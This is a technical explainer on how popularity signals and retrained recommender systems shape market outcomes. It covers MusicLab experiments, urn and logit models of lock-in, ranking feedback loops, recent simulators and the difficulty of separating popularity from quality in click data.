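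The figures from Salganik and Watts support this. In the list experiment, visitors who saw counts played an average of 3.5 songs and downloaded 1.4, compared with 3.9 and 1.5 in the independent world. In the 2005 repeat, they again played fewer songs with counts (7.2 against 8.1) but downloaded slightly more (1.4 against 1.2). Hogg and Lerman found that counts also reduced the time people spent on the task by about 20 percent. People seem to have used the counts mostly to save effort. But everyone in these experiments had already agreed to take part, so the results provide little evidence about whether a high count would persuade someone to click instead of leaving the site.

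The MusicLab model cannot be used to answer that question either, because every step of the simulation produces a play whatever the counts are. In the language-model version of MusicLab by Hashemi and colleagues, each "yes" raises a count that later agents see. This version has a similar limit because its agents have a fixed number of selections, whereas the human visitors could sample as many songs as they liked.

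How the effect grows matters more over the life of a market than for any single visitor, because it helps determine whether an early lead becomes permanent. The experimental evidence is mixed. Hogg and Lerman compared the first 100 users in each experiment with later users, who saw a wider range of counts, and found that the later users' responses did not vary significantly more. This result is consistent with a ceiling on the effect, but also with people comparing the counts on the page with one another and ignoring their absolute size. The experiment could not show which people used, because absolute counts and relative measures moved together too closely.

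In MusicLab's grid experiment, Hendricks and colleagues found that the effect of a given download fraction on plays more than doubled between the first 200 visitors and the last 200. This is sensible, since a fraction based on 500 people is better evidence than one based on 10. The MusicLab model predicts a change in this direction because downloads accumulate while the weight given to appeal stays fixed, but a model that uses only the current share doesn't predict it.

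Krumme and colleagues modelled plays rather than individual visitors, after finding that people who played many songs favoured the same ones as people who played few. Their simulated visitors therefore have no personal tastes, and a song's download rate stays the same even when its count attracts many people it doesn't suit. This assumption is doubtful for a personalised recommender, because it makes sending everyone to the same song look better than it is.

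Borghesi and Bouchaud include personal taste in their model. In the version they fitted to MusicLab, one person's taste varies from song to song about five times as much as the songs' general attractiveness does. With J at 0.30, a song with three times the average share gets a bonus of 0.6, which is three times the standard deviation of general attractiveness but well below the standard deviation of personal taste (1). In this model, popularity can easily lift a mediocre song above a slightly better one, but it will rarely lead people to choose a song they strongly dislike.

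## When does a popularity term let early luck decide the winner?

A popularity term makes each choice depend on earlier ones, but it does not always make an early lead permanent. That depends on how strongly the next choice responds to an item's share of past purchases. The lead tends to grow if a one-percentage-point rise in that share raises the item's chance of getting the next purchase by more than one point, and tends to fade if the chance rises by less.

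### The Pólya urn

The borderline case is the Pólya urn, a classic model in probability theory. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with a new ball of the same colour, and repeats this many times. If red balls stand for purchases of one item and blue balls for purchases of its rival, an item's chance of getting the next purchase equals its share of purchases so far.

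The share of red balls eventually settles, because the thousandth ball changes it much less than the tenth. From this start, it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100 percent. Starting with more balls reduces the effect of luck. With 100 of each colour, the final share of red will almost certainly be between 40 and 60 percent.

In the MusicLab model, the α imaginary downloads divided among the songs at the start correspond to these first balls. If all 48 songs were identical and equally visible, their long-run shares would still vary around the average of 2.1 percent, with a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point when α is 200 and half a point when α is 900.

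In a more general urn, the chance of drawing red can be any function of red's current share. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* explains how to find where the share settles. The share drifts up wherever the chance of red is higher than the share, and down wherever it is lower. If the function is continuous, the share can settle only where the two are equal. Some of these points are stable, meaning the drift brings the share back after a small move in either direction. At an unstable point, the drift makes a small move larger, and because random draws keep moving the share, it never settles there.

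### When users respond to a power of market share

In the model of Maldonado and colleagues, users try items in proportion to visibility times market share to the power r, and then buy with a probability equal to the item's quality. If positions stay fixed and we ignore visits without a purchase, the chance that the next purchase is item i is:

P(next purchase is i) = vᵢqᵢφᵢʳ / (sum of vⱼqⱼφⱼʳ over all items j)

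With two items, it is easier to work with ratios. Let R be the first item's share divided by the second's, and let k be v₁q₁ / v₂q₂, the first item's advantage in visibility and quality. The odds that the next purchase goes to the first item are then kRʳ. The shares are at rest when these odds equal the current ratio:

R = kRʳ, so R = k^(1/(1 − r))

When r is below 1, this point is stable. If the first item's lead is larger than this, the odds that the next purchase is the first item are lower than R, so the lead shrinks. If the lead is smaller, it grows. The same reasoning extends to any number of items and gives a single equilibrium in which each item's share is proportional to (vᵢqᵢ)^(1/(1 − r)).

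Without a popularity term, two equally visible items with qualities of 0.6 and 0.5 would get about 55 and 45 percent of purchases. With r at 0.5, the ratio of their purchases is 1.2 squared, or 1.44, and the split is about 59 to 41. With r at 0.8, the ratio is 1.2 to the fifth power, and the split is about 71 to 29. Popularity increases the better item's lead, but early luck has no lasting effect. *Pricing under a multinomial logit model with non linear network effects* (2020) also finds a single equilibrium for r between 0 and 1 when users can choose to buy nothing.

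When r is 1, the odds that the next purchase is the first item are kR. If k is above 1, these odds are always higher than the current ratio R, so the first item's share keeps rising towards 100 percent. *On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (Van Hentenryck, Abeliuk and colleagues, 2015) proves that the best item takes the whole market when the list is in order of quality. In any other fixed order, the item with the highest value of visibility multiplied by quality wins. If two items are equal on this measure, the model becomes a Pólya urn and their market shares settle at a random split.

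The better item can take over the market extremely slowly. Suppose two items with qualities 0.6 and 0.5 have 50 purchases each. Without chance variation, the better one would have about 60 percent of the market after 1,000 purchases in total, and would need about 30 million to reach 90 percent.

When r is above 1, the resting point still exists but is unstable. With r at 2, it is at R = 1/k, which is 1/1.2 in the example, or a share of about 45 percent for the better item. The drift is towards the better item taking the whole market when its share is above that level, and towards the worse item when it is below. Chance can still move the share back across 45 percent, especially early on, when each purchase changes it a lot.

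The survey describes a method, credited to Herman Rubin, for calculating how often the worse item wins. Each item has its own random clock, which rings whenever someone buys the item and runs faster as purchases accumulate. With r at 2, the clocks speed up so quickly that each would ring infinitely often in a finite time. The item whose clock does so first wins, and the other never sells again. For qualities of 0.6 and 0.5, the worse item wins about 41 percent of the time if both items start with one purchase, about 25 percent if they start with 10 each, and about 1 percent if they start with 100 each.

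### When market share adds to utility

In the logit with J times market share added to utility, the strength of influence also has a threshold. With two equally good items, and x for the first one's share, the chance that the next user chooses the first item is:

P(first item) = 1 / (1 + exp(−J(2x − 1)))

At an even split, each additional percentage point of market share raises this chance by J/2 percentage points. The even split is therefore stable when J is below 2 and unstable when J is above 2. With J at 3, an item that happens to reach 60 percent of the market has a 65 percent chance of getting the next purchase, and its share tends to rise until it reaches about 93 percent, where the share and the chance are equal again. Luck decides which of the two items ends up with the larger share.

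*Social Influence and Evolution of Market Share* (Ceyhan, Mousavi and Saberi, 2011) shows that inequality in this model increases with social influence and that strong enough influence produces a monopoly. With two equal items, the monopoly is never complete because popularity can add at most J to an item's utility. Even when J is 5, the less popular item keeps about 1 percent of the market.

In this model, a big enough difference in quality prevents the weaker item from winning. Suppose J is 3 and users would choose the better item 1.2 times as often if the two were equally popular. If the better item's share falls below about 41 percent, it tends to lose more share and can end up with only 10 percent. If users would choose it more than about 1.5 times as often, it wins from any starting share. In the previous model with r at 2, a large enough early lead can beat a better item however much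 better that item is.

The threshold of 2 applies only when there are two items. With 48 equal items, the even split remains stable until J reaches 48, but a hit with around 80 percent of the market can also sustain itself once J is above about 6.6. When J is between about 6.6 and 48, the same simulated market can stay even or produce a single dominant hit, depending on its history, so a developer who ran it only from an even start might never see the hit.

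Users can also follow others without looking at total counts. In one example from *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025), each newcomer looks at three randomly chosen earlier choices, follows the majority with probability p, and otherwise chooses the minority option. The even split is stable until p reaches 5/6, or about 83 percent. If newcomers follow the majority 80 percent of the time, the market still ends evenly divided, with no permanent winner, but at 90 percent it ends at about 85 to 15.

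### Sorting the list by popularity

So far, each item's position has been fixed. Many websites instead put popular items at the top, as MusicLab did in its list experiment. This creates a second feedback loop, because purchases improve an item's position and a better position brings more purchases. This loop can make an early lead permanent even if users never see popularity counts or ignore them.

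Analytis, Gelastopoulos and Stojic (2019), in *Ranking-based rich-get-richer processes*, analyse a list of links sorted by clicks. Each user looks at a link with a probability that depends on its position and clicks if the link is relevant. They prove that the order of the links eventually stops changing. Any order in which each link gets clicks at a higher rate than the link below it has some chance of becoming the final one, whatever the initial click counts.

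The condition is easy to meet when position bias is strong. Suppose users look at the top link 80 percent of the time, the second 50 percent and the third 30 percent, and the three links are relevant to 60, 50 and 40 percent of users. These are the click rates in the best and worst orders:

| Position | Best link first | Click rate | Worst link first | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 60% relevant | 48% | 40% relevant | 32% |
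| Second | 50% relevant | 25% | 50% relevant | 25% |
| Third | 40% relevant | 12% | 60% relevant | 18% |

All six orders can last. With the worst link first, users click 0.75 relevant links on average, compared with 0.85 in the best order. With weaker position bias, some of these orders would give way to better ones. For example, if users looked at the second link 70 percent of the time, a link relevant to 50 percent of users could not permanently stay above one relevant to 60 percent, because the second link would get clicks from 42 percent of users and the top link from only 40 percent.

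Sorting can also undo the self-correction that the power model has when r is below 1. The items with qualities 0.6 and 0.5 show this when r is 0.5 and the top position is twice as visible as the second. If the worse item reaches the top early, its visibility times its quality is 2 × 0.5/0.6, or about 1.67, times that of the better item. Squaring this ratio gives 2.8, so the worse item settles at about 74 percent of the market and stays on top. With equal visibility, it would have settled at 41 percent, however well it started.

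Tennenholtz and colleagues simulated a policy that ranks items by past selections, a natural choice for a recommender that cannot observe quality directly and uses popularity as a substitute. The simulated users responded only to quality and position. In a lucky run, high-quality items moved to the top early, but in an unlucky run, low-quality items got there first and stayed. The loss of user benefit in an unlucky run grows in proportion to the number of users, because the policy never corrects the ranking.

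Their model of users who do respond to popularity caps the popularity term, which limits the first feedback loop. If all items have the same cap and each eventually gets enough selections to reach it, popularity gives every item the same bonus, and an early lead no longer affects users' choices between them. But a policy that shows only the most-selected items may leave others off the slate, where they cannot gain selections.

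The effect of position bias can also depend on a threshold. *Opinion Dynamics via Search Engines (and other Algorithmic Gatekeepers)* (2018) models search engines and finds that when its attention-bias parameter is above 1, popularity-based ranking widens the expected gap in clicks between two websites that differ only in their initial rank.

Van Hentenryck and colleagues ran the MusicLab model 400 times for each of several ways of ordering a list of 50 songs, with 20,000 plays in each run. Sorting the songs by downloads made the results highly unpredictable. When the songs were sorted by quality, the best one always received the most downloads.

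### How long is the long run?

The results about market share assume a fixed catalogue, users with identical choice probabilities and a market that runs forever. They also usually assume that each user tries only one item, but this matters less. In *Trial-Offer Markets with Continuation*, Van Hentenryck, Flores and Berbeglia (2016) let users who decline an item try another. When the list was ordered by quality, each item's chance of being the next purchase was the same as when users could try only one.

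The fixed catalogue matters more because real catalogues constantly gain new items. Suppose an item of quality 0.6 enters with one purchase and competes with an equally visible item of quality 0.5 that has 1,000. The new item's market share is 0.1 percent. With r at 0.5, its chance of getting the next purchase is about 3.7 percent, so it should gain ground quickly. With r at 1, the chance is only 0.12 percent, and with r at 2 it is about one in a million, even though the new item is better.

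Differences in taste make lock-in less likely. *Discrete Choices under Social Influence* (2007) studies people deciding whether to buy a single product. If they are all identical and influence one another, the market can end with everyone buying or nobody buying. If their tastes vary, multiple outcomes are possible only when influence is strong enough relative to the spread of tastes. The logit's threshold works similarly, because the influence strength J is measured against the random part of utility. Doubling that random part has the same effect on choices between equally good items as halving J, so a J of 3 would act like 1.5, which is too weak to make one of two equal items dominate.

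These results assume unlimited time, which makes it hard to use them to predict what will happen in a real market. Suppose again that the items with qualities 0.6 and 0.5 have 50 purchases each, and ignore chance variation. After 1,000 purchases in total, about the size of a MusicLab world, the better item has about 59 percent of the market if r is 0.9, 60 percent if r is 1, and 61 percent if r is 1.1. It would be hard to tell these values of r apart with an experiment of that size. But in the long run, the better item always ends up with about 86 percent of the market if r is 0.9, while a large enough early lead can give the worse item the whole market if r is 1.1. A developer who fits r to a short experiment may therefore predict long-run market shares badly, even if the model is accurate in the short run.

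Krumme and colleagues extended their simulation of the list experiment from 2,500 plays to 100,000. Inequality rose from 0.52 to 0.69, still far from a monopoly. Downloads per 100 plays rose from about 39 to 51, because users increasingly tried better songs. Unpredictability fell only from 0.012 to 0.0083, so about 20 percent of downloads in one world would still have to move to other songs to match another world.

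Without social influence, unpredictability almost disappeared. Krumme and colleagues report a value of 0.00005, which seems too low, since sampling error alone should produce about 0.0008. Unpredictability in the worlds with influence was still about ten times that higher value. In this simulation, 40 times as many plays led users to better songs on average but did not erase the effects of early luck. Krumme and colleagues doubt that a real market would reach even several thousand plays without outside influences such as marketing.

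## How do popularity-sensitive users and retrained recommenders produce popularity bias?

Sorting a list by downloads can keep a mediocre song at the top even if users ignore popularity. Most modern recommenders score items with a model instead of a simple count, but they train that model on records of what people chose, and popular items dominate those records. The result can be popularity bias, in which popular items are shown or chosen more often than their quality warrants.

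Popularity bias has three possible sources. Users may prefer popular items. The ranker, the part of a recommender that scores and orders items, may favour them. Popularity may also help the people who make the items improve, since an audience brings them money, practice and feedback. A simulation can include any combination of the three.

### From choices to retraining and back

The loop begins when the system logs a user's choice from a slate. The developers retrain the ranker on the log periodically, perhaps once a month. The new ranker gives some items more exposure and others less, so users then choose from different slates, and the system logs those choices too.

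The log covers only the slates users saw, so a ranker trained on it can give low scores to items that users would like but were never shown. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, call this problem algorithmic confounding.

Suppose three songs, A, B and C, are equally good, and by chance they receive 36, 33 and 31 of the first 100 choices. Each slate holds two songs. The table gives each song's chance of being chosen next, depending on whether the ranker and the users favour popular songs.

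| | Users ignore the counts | Users choose in proportion to the counts |
|---|---|---|
| Random slates | A 33%, B 33%, C 33% | A 35%, B 33%, C 32% |
| Slates of the two most-chosen songs | A 50%, B 50%, C 0% | A 52%, B 48%, C 0% |

In this example, the ranker causes nearly all of the popularity bias. If it always shows the top two items, C's share of the log falls from 31 percent to about 8 percent after another 300 choices.

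To include the third source, a simulation would let an item's quality rise as more users choose it. Suppose A's band spends the income from its small early lead on a better recording. A would then deserve its larger audience, and a test comparing final popularity with final quality would find no bias, even though the improvement came from luck. Chaney and colleagues exclude this source by keeping quality fixed, and none of the 2025 and 2026 simulators discussed below includes creators who respond to demand. These simulators therefore cannot show what happens to a promising band that never finds an audience.

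### The ranker can do it alone

Chaney and colleagues simulate 100 users whose choice rule has no popularity term. Each user has fixed tastes and knows, on average, 98 percent of an item's value to them. At every step, the user multiplies each item's known value by a factor that shrinks further down the list, then chooses the item with the highest result. An item in tenth place needs about 6.3 times the known value of the item in first place to beat it.

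The researchers compared four real recommendation methods with two benchmarks, one that recommended items in random order and one that used each user's true preferences. They trained the recommenders either once or at every step. More cycles of the loop made users' choices more alike without making the users better off. Users who did relatively badly tended to be those whose choices had become most like other users' choices. Repeated training also strengthened the recommenders' effect on how consumption was distributed across items. But two recommenders could make users equally alike and still produce different distributions, so popularity bias has to be measured separately from similarity between users.

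Mansoury and colleagues ran a similar loop in 2020, also with users who chose by position, and found that it amplified popularity bias. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes a study of this kind that followed three recommenders over time: one based on similar users, one that learns a ranking for each user, and one that suggests the most popular items.

Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach also removed the position effect in *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*. Their users pick one item from a list of 30, and every item has the same chance of being picked. The researchers retrained the rankers after each round, using movie, music and shopping data, and some rankers still became more biased towards popular items over time. Re-ranking the lists to give less popular items more space could lastingly reduce the bias if the researchers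 set the strength of the re-ranking appropriately.

However, users who pick at random are not neutral, because they lack taste as well as a preference for popular items. In this simulation, they rate whatever they pick at about four stars out of five. Their choices cannot correct a ranker that promotes a bad item, while real users might correct it by ignoring the item.

A simulation can also vary users' preference for popular items gradually. Yao and colleagues use a softmax in which α sets how strongly users prefer items with a chosen attribute. If that attribute is popularity, setting α to zero removes the preference, and a negative α makes users avoid popular items. Running the same ranker with several values of α would show how much of the final bias depends on the users.

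### Do people seek out popular items?

Whether simulated users should favour popular items depends on whether real people do. According to Holzleitner and colleagues, Hazrati and Ricci looked for three habits in several sets of real choices: choosing mainly popular items, recent items or highly rated items. They found each habit in a large percentage of users, and then gave simulated users one of the three.

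They then simulated populations with each habit under several recommenders. Both the habit and the recommender significantly affected how choices spread over the catalogue. Some effects of a recommender appeared with every habit, while others depended on the habit. Under every recommender, a preference for recent items made choices less diverse in the long run than a preference for popular ones. This is probably because people who want something new all choose from the same few releases, whereas the popular items include many old favourites.

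Habits in past data are hard to interpret, since people may have chosen popular items only because a recommender showed them. Ricci (2025), in *Trustworthy Recommender Systems for Social Good*, compares the problem to estimating a new drug's effect from the records of patients who may have been taking another, unknown drug.

In an earlier simulator from the same group, which Ricci also describes, popularity instead affects which items users consider, not how much they want them. Users know about only the items the recommender suggests, popular items, and items that match their tastes. An item's utility is the rating the user would probably give it, and recommending the item doubles its utility. Users choose by softmax, so raising an item's utility from 4 to 8 multiplies its chance of being chosen, relative to any other item's, by about 55. The researchers chose doubling because it led users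 to take one of the ten recommended items 60 to 70 percent of the time.

With Amazon data on apps, games and Kindle books, personalised recommenders spread choices more evenly than those that showed everyone the same items, but rarely more evenly than having no recommender.

Some reliance on popularity can also help good items. Suppose people who choose independently pick the better of two items 55 percent of the time. After 200 such choices, the better item will lead about nine times out of ten, so a newcomer who picks the leader is much more likely to get the better item than one who chooses independently. This works only if enough of the earlier choices were independent.

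Nematzadeh, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2017) modeled this trade-off in *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality*. An exploration cost determines how closely people in the model stick to the most popular items. At intermediate values, choosing popular items helps the best items reach the top. Outside that range, it is more likely to hold them back.

### Two years of simulated shopping

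*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) and *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) each present a simulator that combines users who respond to popularity with rankers that retrain on the results.

Whenever a simulated user is about to choose an item, a random draw decides how. With probability η, which the researchers call the adoption rate, the user takes something from the recommender's top 20. Otherwise the user chooses independently of the recommender, from a set of candidates. Of these, 40 percent come from the most popular items overall, 40 percent from the user's own most frequent choices, and 20 percent from a random selection of items new to the user. The choice among the candidates is a softmax with this utility for user u and item i:

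V = c_u + G_u log(1 + s_i) + λ / (1 + s_i) + random noise

The first part, c_u, is the user's average number of interactions. It is the same for every item, so it cancels out in the softmax and doesn't affect the user's choice. The count s_i is the number of times users have chosen item i so far. G_u is the Gini coefficient of the user's own past choices, so people who concentrate on a few items respond more strongly to popularity. The third part is a boost for rare items, with strength λ.

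For a user with G_u at 0.4, and with λ set to 1 for illustration (the 2026 paper does not state its value), the two parts that depend on past choices add up as follows:

| Times chosen before | Popularity part | Rarity boost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 0.92 | 0.10 | 1.02 |
| 99 | 1.84 | 0.01 | 1.85 |
| 999 | 2.76 | 0.001 | 2.76 |

The boost makes an unchosen item about as attractive as one chosen nine times, but it hardly affects more popular items. Above nine choices, each tenfold increase in popularity adds 0.92 to an item's utility, slightly less than one standard deviation of the random noise.

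The formula has no term for how much a particular user likes a particular item. Personal taste enters only through the candidates from the user's own history. Someone who buys the same obscure tea every week has a high G_u, so the formula makes that person more inclined to choose popular items.

Both papers start from real Amazon purchases and simulate two more years, retraining the recommenders every month. The 2025 version has 2,191 users and 1,561 items, which are product categories, not individual products. Barlacchi and colleagues compared six trained recommenders and a list of the most popular items, at adoption rates from 0 to 1.

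They measured diversity with two Gini coefficients. The individual one shows how unevenly a user's purchases are spread over the items that user has bought, and the collective one shows how unevenly everyone's purchases are spread over all items. A lower value means more diversity. As the adoption rate rose from 0 to 1, individual diversity increased, with the coefficient falling by 11 to 35 percent depending on the recommender. But collective diversity fell under most recommenders, by as much as 28 percent under LightGCN, which learns from the network of links between users and items. The exception was NeuMF, a neural network and the most accurate recommender, under which collective diversity was about the same with full adoption as with none.

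"Individual diversity" here measures how evenly a user's purchases are spread, not how many different things they buy. A user who buys two things equally often has a Gini coefficient of 0, the most diverse score possible, while someone who buys 30 things unevenly scores as less diverse. At full adoption, LightGCN's users still counted as more diverse individually, even though it recommended only the 20 most popular categories and purchases of everything else stopped.

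### Does individual diversity rise or fall?

The 2026 paper revises the finding about individual diversity. Barlacchi and colleagues used eight recommenders and added listening records from the music site Last.fm, with 366 users and 9,254 artists. At the end of the simulation, users with higher adoption rates again generally had more diverse individual consumption, especially on Last.fm. A high adoption rate gave users a more diverse start, but individual diversity fell over time at every adoption rate, under every recommender and in both data sets.

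The tested rates included zero, at which users never follow a recommendation, so the recommender cannot be the only cause of the decline. Part of the decline may only reflect the growing number of purchases counted. For example, a user might buy three products with fixed probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent. If their first three purchases happen to be one of each, their Gini coefficient is 0. After 100 purchases it will be about 0.33, although their habits have not changed. Measuring each month's purchases separately, with the same number of purchases per user, would help separate this effect from a real narrowing of what users buy.

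The collective results differed between shopping and music. In the Amazon data, the SpectralCF recommender raised the collective Gini coefficient from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption. In one comparison under this recommender, coffee had 36 percent more purchases at an adoption rate of 0.8 than at 0.2, and electrical outlets had 86 percent fewer. On Last.fm, the adoption rate had only a mild effect on the collective coefficient. The most popular music gained almost no new listeners, and its extra plays came mostly from people who already listened to it. In both data sets, concentration grew more slowly as the simulation went on.

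These simulators are more realistic than that of Chaney and colleagues because they start from real records instead of invented users, include newer kinds of recommenders, allow repeat purchases and can vary how often people follow recommendations. Chaney and colleagues had already used repeated retraining, at every step.

### One rule for everyone?

Most simulations give all their users the same choice model. In *From Monolith to Mosaic*, Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera (2025) tested how well such universal models match individual people. They used film ratings by 2,461 people, trained five recommenders on one year of data, and simulated the next two years in steps of 30 days. At each step, a recommender suggested ten films and a choice model picked from them. They tried 14 versions of the choice model, including one that always picked the two films on the list that were most popular in the data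 from before the simulation.

They then compared the genre mix in each simulated user's history with that in the same person's real history. No version was the best match for more than about a quarter of users. The popularity rule was the best match for between 0.8 and 9.5 percent of users, depending on the recommender, and the worst match for up to 30.6 percent.

The comparison is not quite fair, because the versions also differ in how many films they pick. One family of rules picks about 0.45 films per step at its lowest setting and 3.4 at its highest, while the real people rated about two. A simulated user that picks almost nothing keeps a history close to the real one it started with, which probably helps explain why rules that pick few films did well. Ungruh and colleagues acknowledge that the number of picks affects their measures.

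It is fairer to compare the popularity rule with the two other rules that always pick two films, one taking the top two and the other taking two at random. On average, the popularity rule matched real genres slightly worse than both under four of the five recommenders, and better than both only when the recommender suggested films at random. This may be because trained recommenders already favour popular films, and a user who picks the most popular ones on the list adds to that preference. But the differences are small, and genres only indirectly show whether simulated users choose too many popular films.

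The researchers also built a "mosaic" model that gives each person whichever rule fitted them best under one recommender, and tested it under the other four. It narrowly beat every universal model under three of them. Under the recommender where it did best, the average match rose from 0.873 to 0.878 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This may overstate the benefit, because the researchers chose each person's rule using the same two years of behaviour they used to test it. A stronger test would choose the rules from the first year and predict the second.

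### How much of the bias did the modeller put in?

Some of the popularity bias in the simulators of Barlacchi and colleagues comes from assumptions about users. Popularity determines 40 percent of the candidate set for an independent choice, and it also raises the utility of popular items. The collective Gini coefficient of 0.71 with no adoption therefore reflects these assumptions as well as uneven demand in the original data, where coffee outsells electrical outlets for reasons that have little to do with social influence. Measuring how much the assumptions contribute would require a run with no recommender and no popularity term.

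The adoption rate cannot serve this purpose, because changing it alters both sources at once. With no adoption, every choice uses the users' popularity term and none use the ranker, while with full adoption every choice comes from the ranker's list and the popularity term has no effect. The rise from 0.71 to 0.95 is therefore the difference between two kinds of popularity bias, and the ranker's own contribution could be larger.

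The choice of ranker also matters, and part of its effect appears before the loop begins. In the 2026 paper's initial tests on Amazon data, SpectralCF's recommendations covered only 1.7 percent of the catalogue. DCN-V2 and BPR covered 4.1 and 7.5 percent, and the other five recommenders covered at least 39 percent. Collective concentration rose most sharply with adoption under the three recommenders with the lowest coverage. If everyone chooses from about 25 items, their choices will be concentrated even without retraining. Training each ranker only once in the simulation, as Chaney and colleagues did in one condition, would show how much retraining adds to the concentration.

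Whether choices become more or less concentrated over time may depend on a detail as small as whether users can choose the same item more than once. In the earlier simulator from Ricci's group, users can choose each item only once, as people usually do with books, and choices became more evenly spread as the simulation went on. In the simulators of Barlacchi and colleagues, people can buy the same item repeatedly, and choices became more concentrated. The simulators also differ in other ways, but this rule could explain the contrast, because a popular item eventually runs out of new buyers if each person can buy it only once.

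Checking a choice model against real behaviour helps, but the result depends on which aspect of behaviour the developer checks. Hazrati and Ricci, in *Learning Choice Models for Simulating Users' Interactions with Recommender Systems*, point out that researchers had proposed plausible choice models without showing that they produce choices close to real ones. In their comparison, a machine-learning model better predicted individual choices, while a simple logit came closer to the real spread of choices over items. Measuring popularity bias requires an accurate spread, but a model could match the real spread by giving its users too strong a preference for popular items and too little personal taste. It would then give the wrong answer when a new ranker changed what those users saw.

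## Can popularity be told apart from quality in the data?

A developer who wants a realistic popularity term would probably try to estimate it from a company's click log. Suppose song A has 1,000 earlier downloads and 20 percent of the users who see it click on it, while song B has 100 downloads and 10 percent click. Perhaps users ignore the counts and A is the better song, which is also why it has more downloads. Or perhaps the songs are equally good, A had a lucky start, and its higher count doubles its chance of a click. The first explanation implies a popularity term of zero and the second a strong one, but both fit the log. More clicks of the same kind would make the two percentages more precise but would not help distinguish the two explanations.

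### The reflection problem

Economists face the same difficulty when they study schools and neighbourhoods. Teenagers in one school may behave alike because they influence one another or because they have similar backgrounds. Manski (1993), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, called this the reflection problem. In a later lecture, *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, Manski (2006) compared it to watching a person and their mirror image move together. Someone who knew nothing about optics could not tell which one causes the other to move, however long they watched.

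In a 1991 working paper with the same title as the 1993 article, Manski (1991) starts from a linear model. A person's expected behaviour is β times the average behaviour of a group, plus the effect of the person's own characteristics. For a recommender, the group can be everyone who sees a certain item, and the item's quality can take the place of personal characteristics:

chance of a click = β × (item's average click rate) + quality

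Quality is the same for everyone who sees the item, so averaging over these users gives:

average click rate = quality / (1 − β)

Song A's 20 percent is consistent with a β of 0 and a quality of 0.20, a β of 0.5 and a quality of 0.10, or a β of 0.75 and a quality of 0.05. Manski proves that in cases like this, no amount of data on behaviour can determine β.

In this model, A ranks above B whatever β is, so a recommender could still order the songs correctly. But it could not predict what would happen if the website displayed a click rate 10 points too high. The true click rate would stay the same if β is 0 and immediately rise by 5 points if β is 0.5.

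Popular items usually have some appeal that the developer has not measured, so ignoring it probably makes the popularity term too strong. *Correcting for endogeneity in behavioral choice models with social influence variables* (Walker, Ehlers and colleagues, 2011) reports an error in this direction in Dutch data on how people travel. The model included the share of a person's peers who had chosen each way of travelling. The estimated effect of that share was too large without a correction for unobserved factors that affected the whole peer group.

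The order of events is not enough to separate popularity from quality. Today's clicks cannot cause yesterday's popularity, but a good song was also good yesterday, so its earlier popularity still partly reflects its quality. Manski also warns that timing helps only while behaviour is still changing, and only if the researcher knows how long influence takes to act. A website can at least record which count each visitor saw.

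*Popularity Bias Is Not Always Evil* (2021) separates popularity from quality by assuming that an item's quality never changes while the effect of conformity varies over time. This is plausible for a film, but less so for a Christmas song, which gets more clicks and a higher count every December even if listeners don't influence each other.

*Disentangling User Interest and Conformity for Recommendation with Causal Embedding* (2020) compares the items a user clicked with those the user didn't. Someone who clicks an obscure song rather than a hit is probably interested in that song, but someone who clicks the hit may be interested in it or may be conforming. The comparison is much less informative if the user never saw the hit.

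### Two problems with the same clicks

In the linear model, the log at least puts the items in the right order. Tennenholtz and colleagues show that even this can fail when popularity affects some items more than others. In their model, an item's disposition is the sum of its quality, its popularity up to a ceiling, and its position. Their example has two items and a slate with room for one, so position plays no part. Here it is with a quality difference of 0.4:

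| | Quality | Popularity ceiling | Total at the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1, item 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Problem 1, item 2 | −0.2 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Problem 2, item 1 | −0.2 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Problem 2, item 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |

Item 1 is better in problem 1 and item 2 is better in problem 2. A ranker does not know which problem it faces and observes only clicks. Once both items have reached their ceilings, the chance of a click is the same for either item in either problem:

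e / (1 + e) ≈ 0.73

(The paper's main text misprints this as e/(1 − e), which is negative.) From then on, further clicks contain no information about which item is better. A ceiling of 1.2 exceeds the maximum of 1 that the paper assumes elsewhere, but lowering all four ceilings by 0.2 would fix this without affecting the argument.

Early clicks contain some information about quality. Before anyone has chosen either item, the better one has a 55 percent chance of a click and the worse one 45 percent. But clicks soon stop providing this evidence. If each selection adds 0.1 to an item's popularity, an item reaches its ceiling after at most 12 selections. A ranker that showed both items until then and made the best possible guess would still pick the wrong one about 30 percent of the time.

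Regret measures the effect of such mistakes as the total benefit users would have received under the best possible policy minus the total they receive under the policy in use. In this model, the benefit of a choice is the chosen item's quality. At the ceiling, showing the better item produces an average benefit of 0.73 × 0.2, or about 0.15 per visitor, and showing the worse one produces a loss of the same size. A ranker that settles on the worse item therefore adds about 0.29 to its regret with every visitor, or about 290 over 1,000 visitors. Alternating between the items would still add about half that much.

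Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that every ranking algorithm has some problem on which its expected regret grows at least in proportion to time. Their proof uses two problems and shows that the total evidence for telling them apart has a fixed limit, so the chance of choosing wrongly never falls to zero.

The example depends on the worse item having the higher ceiling. If popularity could raise every item's click rate by at most the same amount, click rates at the ceiling would rank the items by quality. *Popularity Bias Is Not Always Evil* gives some reason to expect different ceilings. It estimates a separate strength of conformity for each item, on the grounds that people usually conform more over a soap opera than a science documentary.

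Even if the totals differed, long-run click rates would reveal both totals but not how much of each was quality. Removing the ceiling would not help either, because as popularity grew, the chance of a click would approach 100 percent for both items, and the difference due to quality would become too small to measure.

### Learning from differences between users

The two problems look alike because every user responds to popularity in the same way. Suppose instead that half of the users respond only half as strongly. When item 1 reaches its ceiling, its disposition for these users is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 in problem 1 and −0.2 + 0.6 = 0.4 in problem 2. They click it 65 percent of the time in problem 1 and 60 percent in problem 2, and this difference never disappears. With enough visitors, a ranker can therefore distinguish the two problems.

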